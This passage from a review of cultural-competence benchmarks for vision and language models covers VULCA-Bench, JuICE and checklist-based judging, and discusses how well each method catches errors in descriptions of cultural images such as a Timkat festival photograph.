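Across all 374 objects, GPT-4.1-mini recognised the culture in 52% of the photographs and in 55 to 59% of the new pictures, depending on which model had written the description. The new pictures can be easier because an image generator given the word "Japanese" will draw something typically Japanese. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models' descriptions move objects towards the typical look of their culture, and more so than curators' texts. The evidence for the comparison with curators is weak, because although GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions gained 35 objects and the curators' gained 25, those of two other models gained only 25 and 26.

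The main score also misses errors that leave the culture recognisable. The researchers discuss seven cases in detail, and three involve clear conflicts with the object:

- **Pose:** a description gave a figure in a Chinese wall painting a "frontal pose", although people who examined the painting saw the figure from behind.
- **Material:** a description of a Japanese print called yellow lettering gold.
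- **Making:** a description said that an artist had worked in ink on some Chinese stone panels, whose patterns are natural according to the account that the researchers used.

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. The researchers report that GPT-4.1-mini claimed to identify the specific object in 0.49% of the new pictures, compared with 2.67% of the photographs. But the model correctly identified only three of the 374 objects from their photographs, so this test cannot show how much detail the descriptions lost.

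The generator and the recogniser can make mistakes too. Two models correctly described one object as American, but GPT-4.1-mini classified one of the resulting pictures as European Rococo. Some false claims are also about things a picture can't show. A generator given the Timkat description would probably produce much the same picture whether the text said December or January.

### Critiques in five layers

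*VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards interpretation. It pairs 7,410 images of artworks with expert critiques in Chinese and English, and covers eight traditions or collections, though 82% of the pairs concern Western or Chinese art. The researchers divide a critique into five layers, which they illustrate with a Chinese painting of plum blossoms.

| Layer | What the critique covers | Example |
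|---|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception | Colours, lines, composition | Plum blossoms |
| 2. Technical analysis | Medium, materials, craftsmanship | Ink wash |
| 3. Cultural symbolism | Motifs and their meanings | Resilience in adversity |
| 4. Historical context | Period, artist, school | The "Four Gentlemen" tradition |
| 5. Philosophical aesthetics | Ideas about art and beauty | *Qiyun shengdong*, or "spirit resonance" |

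Each tradition has 25 to 30 topics spread over the layers, for a total of 225. A program searches a model's critique for keywords and synonyms that belong to each topic:

coverage = topics found ÷ topics listed for that tradition

A critique of a Chinese painting scores 60% if it contains keywords for 18 of the 30 topics. On a balanced sample of 336 artworks, five models covered 78 to 89% of the topics in the first two layers, but 41 to 58% of those in the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest coverage in both groups of layers, and GPT-4o's coverage dropped the most, from 87% to 47%.

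The experts' own critiques also covered less in the upper layers, falling from at least 93% of the topics in the first two layers to between 70 and 89% in the rest. In the upper layers, where a writer can express an idea in many ways, the keyword search also agreed less well with checks based on meaning. The drop of 31 to 40 points therefore overstates how much models fall behind experts.

A critique earns coverage credit for mentioning a topic even if its claim is false. Yu and colleagues found critiques that mentioned *qiyun shengdong* without explaining where it appeared in the painting. Others applied later artistic conventions to earlier works or confused Persian miniatures with Mughal ones. All of these could still contain the right keywords. Experts judged 78% of the keyword matches correct, and the researchers recommend using the score only as a rough diagnostic.

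A model can earn credit in the first layer by discussing colour and composition, so high coverage there doesn't mean that it recognises cultural objects. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked models about 1,090 cultural concepts, such as dishes and instruments. GPT-5.2 could define 90.5% of them from the name alone, but it scored 44.6% on recognising them in images. Gemma 3 27B scored 82.8% and 43.1%, respectively.

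Models show a similar weakness with videos. In *MINERVA-CULTURAL*, Singh, Nagrani and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,400 open-ended questions about videos from 18 regions and listed the steps a person would take to answer each one. When a model failed, they identified the step where it went wrong, gave it a corrective hint and let it try again. They traced 75% of the failures to errors in visually perceiving cultural elements. A model that describes a tabot as "a wrapped object" may likewise know what a tabot is but fail to recognise one.

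### Can a judge find cultural errors by itself?

Judges of long answers often have no list of errors to look for. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether language models can find cultural and linguistic errors in such answers. It uses text without images, so its results apply to cultural facts and interpretation, not to claims about what an image shows.

The dataset has 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and local languages. Two native speakers and two language models marked errors in each answer. The native speakers then checked each other's marks and the models' marks, and an error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 marked passages, about seven per answer.

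A judge gets credit for finding an error if its marked passage overlaps sufficiently with one in the dataset:

overlap = words in both passages ÷ words in either passage

A marked passage counts as a match if its overlap with an error in the dataset is at least 0.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, 0.51. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked matched errors in the dataset. Claude Opus 4.7 marked fewer passages. It found 36% of the errors, and 55% of the passages it marked were matches.

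The table shows the share of errors found by the six best judges, for five of the types in the dataset.

| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | 36–72% |
| False cultural fact | 38–69% |
| Wrong boundaries of a cultural concept | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation | 25–55% |
| Missing cultural context | 19–31% |

One Indonesian story used the scent of jasmine to evoke a pleasant city, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. A sentence like this can contain a cultural error without stating anything false. Checking claims against Wikipedia found few of the errors that people had validated, with an F1 of 0.20, and using Google Search lowered the F1 to 0.12.

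The judges' precision may be better than it looks because the dataset is incomplete. If a judge marks a real error that the annotators missed or disagreed about, that counts as a false alarm. The human annotators found an average of 2.26 errors per answer, while the dataset contains about seven per answer. Many of these came from the two models, and people accepted them only after seeing them pointed out.

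Using models to build the dataset may also favour judges from the same model families. No judge detected more than 48% of the errors that people had found. A language model also assigned the error types, and it agreed only moderately with people (κ = 0.56), so the differences between neighbouring rows in the table are less certain than the contrast between false facts and missing context.

Gemma 4 31B was a slightly better judge when given definitions and examples of each error type. It found 38.5% of the errors instead of 34.0%, but its precision fell from 59.8% to 52.1%, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44.

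### Judges with a reference answer or a checklist

As Chandak and colleagues found with mathematics questions, judges do better when they can compare an answer with a reference. In the knowledge-editing study, Qwen3-32B graded definitions, facts and the names of objects in images. Nikandrou and colleagues graded 150 answers themselves and measured agreement with a weighted form of κ, which treats large differences in score as worse than small ones:

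weighted κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) ÷ Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)

Here O(i, j) is the share of answers that received score i from a person and j from the judge, and E(i, j) is the share expected by chance. The result was 0.86.

This number is not directly comparable with the 0.51 in *JuICE*, because it measures agreement on the score for a whole answer, while the 0.51 measures success at finding particular errors in texts that average 32 sentences. The researchers also selected the 150 answers to represent different scores, which can produce a higher κ than a sample in which most answers have the same score. The contrast supports using references, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from them. Giving the judges in *JuICE* a list of the errors that annotators found, and asking which ones each answer contained, would help separate the effect of references from the other differences.

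*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind with text-only questions about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and language. Before seeing the models' answers, native speakers listed what a good answer must contain. They then read each answer and added penalties for the errors they found. Five language models used the resulting checklists to grade the answers.

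GPT-5.4 came closest to the native speakers' scores, with an average difference of 10.2 percentage points. The other four judges scored answers too high, by an average of 2.0 to 6.6 points, even though the checklists described the errors. All five had more difficulty with culture than with language. The main problem was criteria that depend on a native speaker's sense of what is appropriate. Only one native speaker graded each answer, so some of the differences may reflect that person's leniency or strictness.

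### Do cultural values predict what models write?

Measuring a model's cultural knowledge or values separately would be easier than grading its texts, but it could replace grading only if the results predicted what the model writes. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, examined part of whether they do, without images. They had six language models write children's stories and explain topics such as elections to people of 193 nationalities.

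The texts did change with the intended reader's nationality. GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children featured Raj, temples and peacocks, and its explanations of politics for Germans mentioned the Bundestag. For most models and tasks, texts for different nationalities differed more from each other than repeated texts for the same nationality did.

Bhatt and Diaz then tested whether countries with similar values received similar texts. For each country, they ranked the others by how many word sequences their texts shared with that country's, and then by how similar their values were in surveys. The typical correlation between the two rankings was slightly positive for Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a set of six measures of national values, and mostly slightly negative for the World Values Survey.

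The paper concludes that separate tests of values and knowledge don't correlate with cultural competence in writing. Its experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares the models' texts with people's survey answers and doesn't test whether a model that scores well on cultural knowledge writes better texts. Shared words are also a poor measure of shared values, since a story about Oliver in London can express the same values as one about Hans in Germany.

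The researchers didn't check whether the cultural details were correct or whether readers welcomed them. A story can have the right names and still get the setting wrong. In one story in *JuICE*, a character in Bangladesh goes to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. To find out whether a model's answers to factual questions predict what it writes, a tester could ask it what people carry at Timkat, then have it describe the photograph and check whether it mentions the tabot.

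### What each method could catch at Timkat

The table shows what each method could grade if a tester applied it to photographs and descriptions like the one of Timkat.

| Method | Visible claims | Cultural facts | Interpretation | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THRONE | Objects on its list | No | No | Objects on its list |
| HQH | Claims that its image notes cover | No | No | Only a missing main answer |
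| LAVE | A short answer with a reference | A short answer with a reference | Only if the reference gives a meaning | Only a missing answer |
| Pothen | No | Five fields | No | Within the five fields |
| Polytropos | By comparing pictures by hand | Whether the culture is recognisable | No | Only those that hide the culture |
| VULCA-Bench | Whether the topic appears | Whether the topic appears | Whether the topic appears | Topics on its list |
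| Judge without references, as in JuICE | No | Some errors | Some errors | Few |
| Native speakers' checklist | Only if the checklist's authors use the image | Listed points | Listed points | Listed points |

A score that counts only errors would, like CHAIR, tend to give higher scores to models that write less. The Timkat description makes seven claims, not counting the interpretation, and five of them (71%) are correct, but a model that wrote only "People in white" would score 100%.

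To score coverage, a tester might list six points a good description should include: the wrapped object, the umbrella, the drummers, the name of the festival, what it commemorates and what the object is. The longer description includes four of the six (67%), even though it gets the umbrella's colour wrong, while "People in white" includes none. People who know Timkat need to write the list, because someone unfamiliar with the festival would probably include the umbrella and leave out the tabot.
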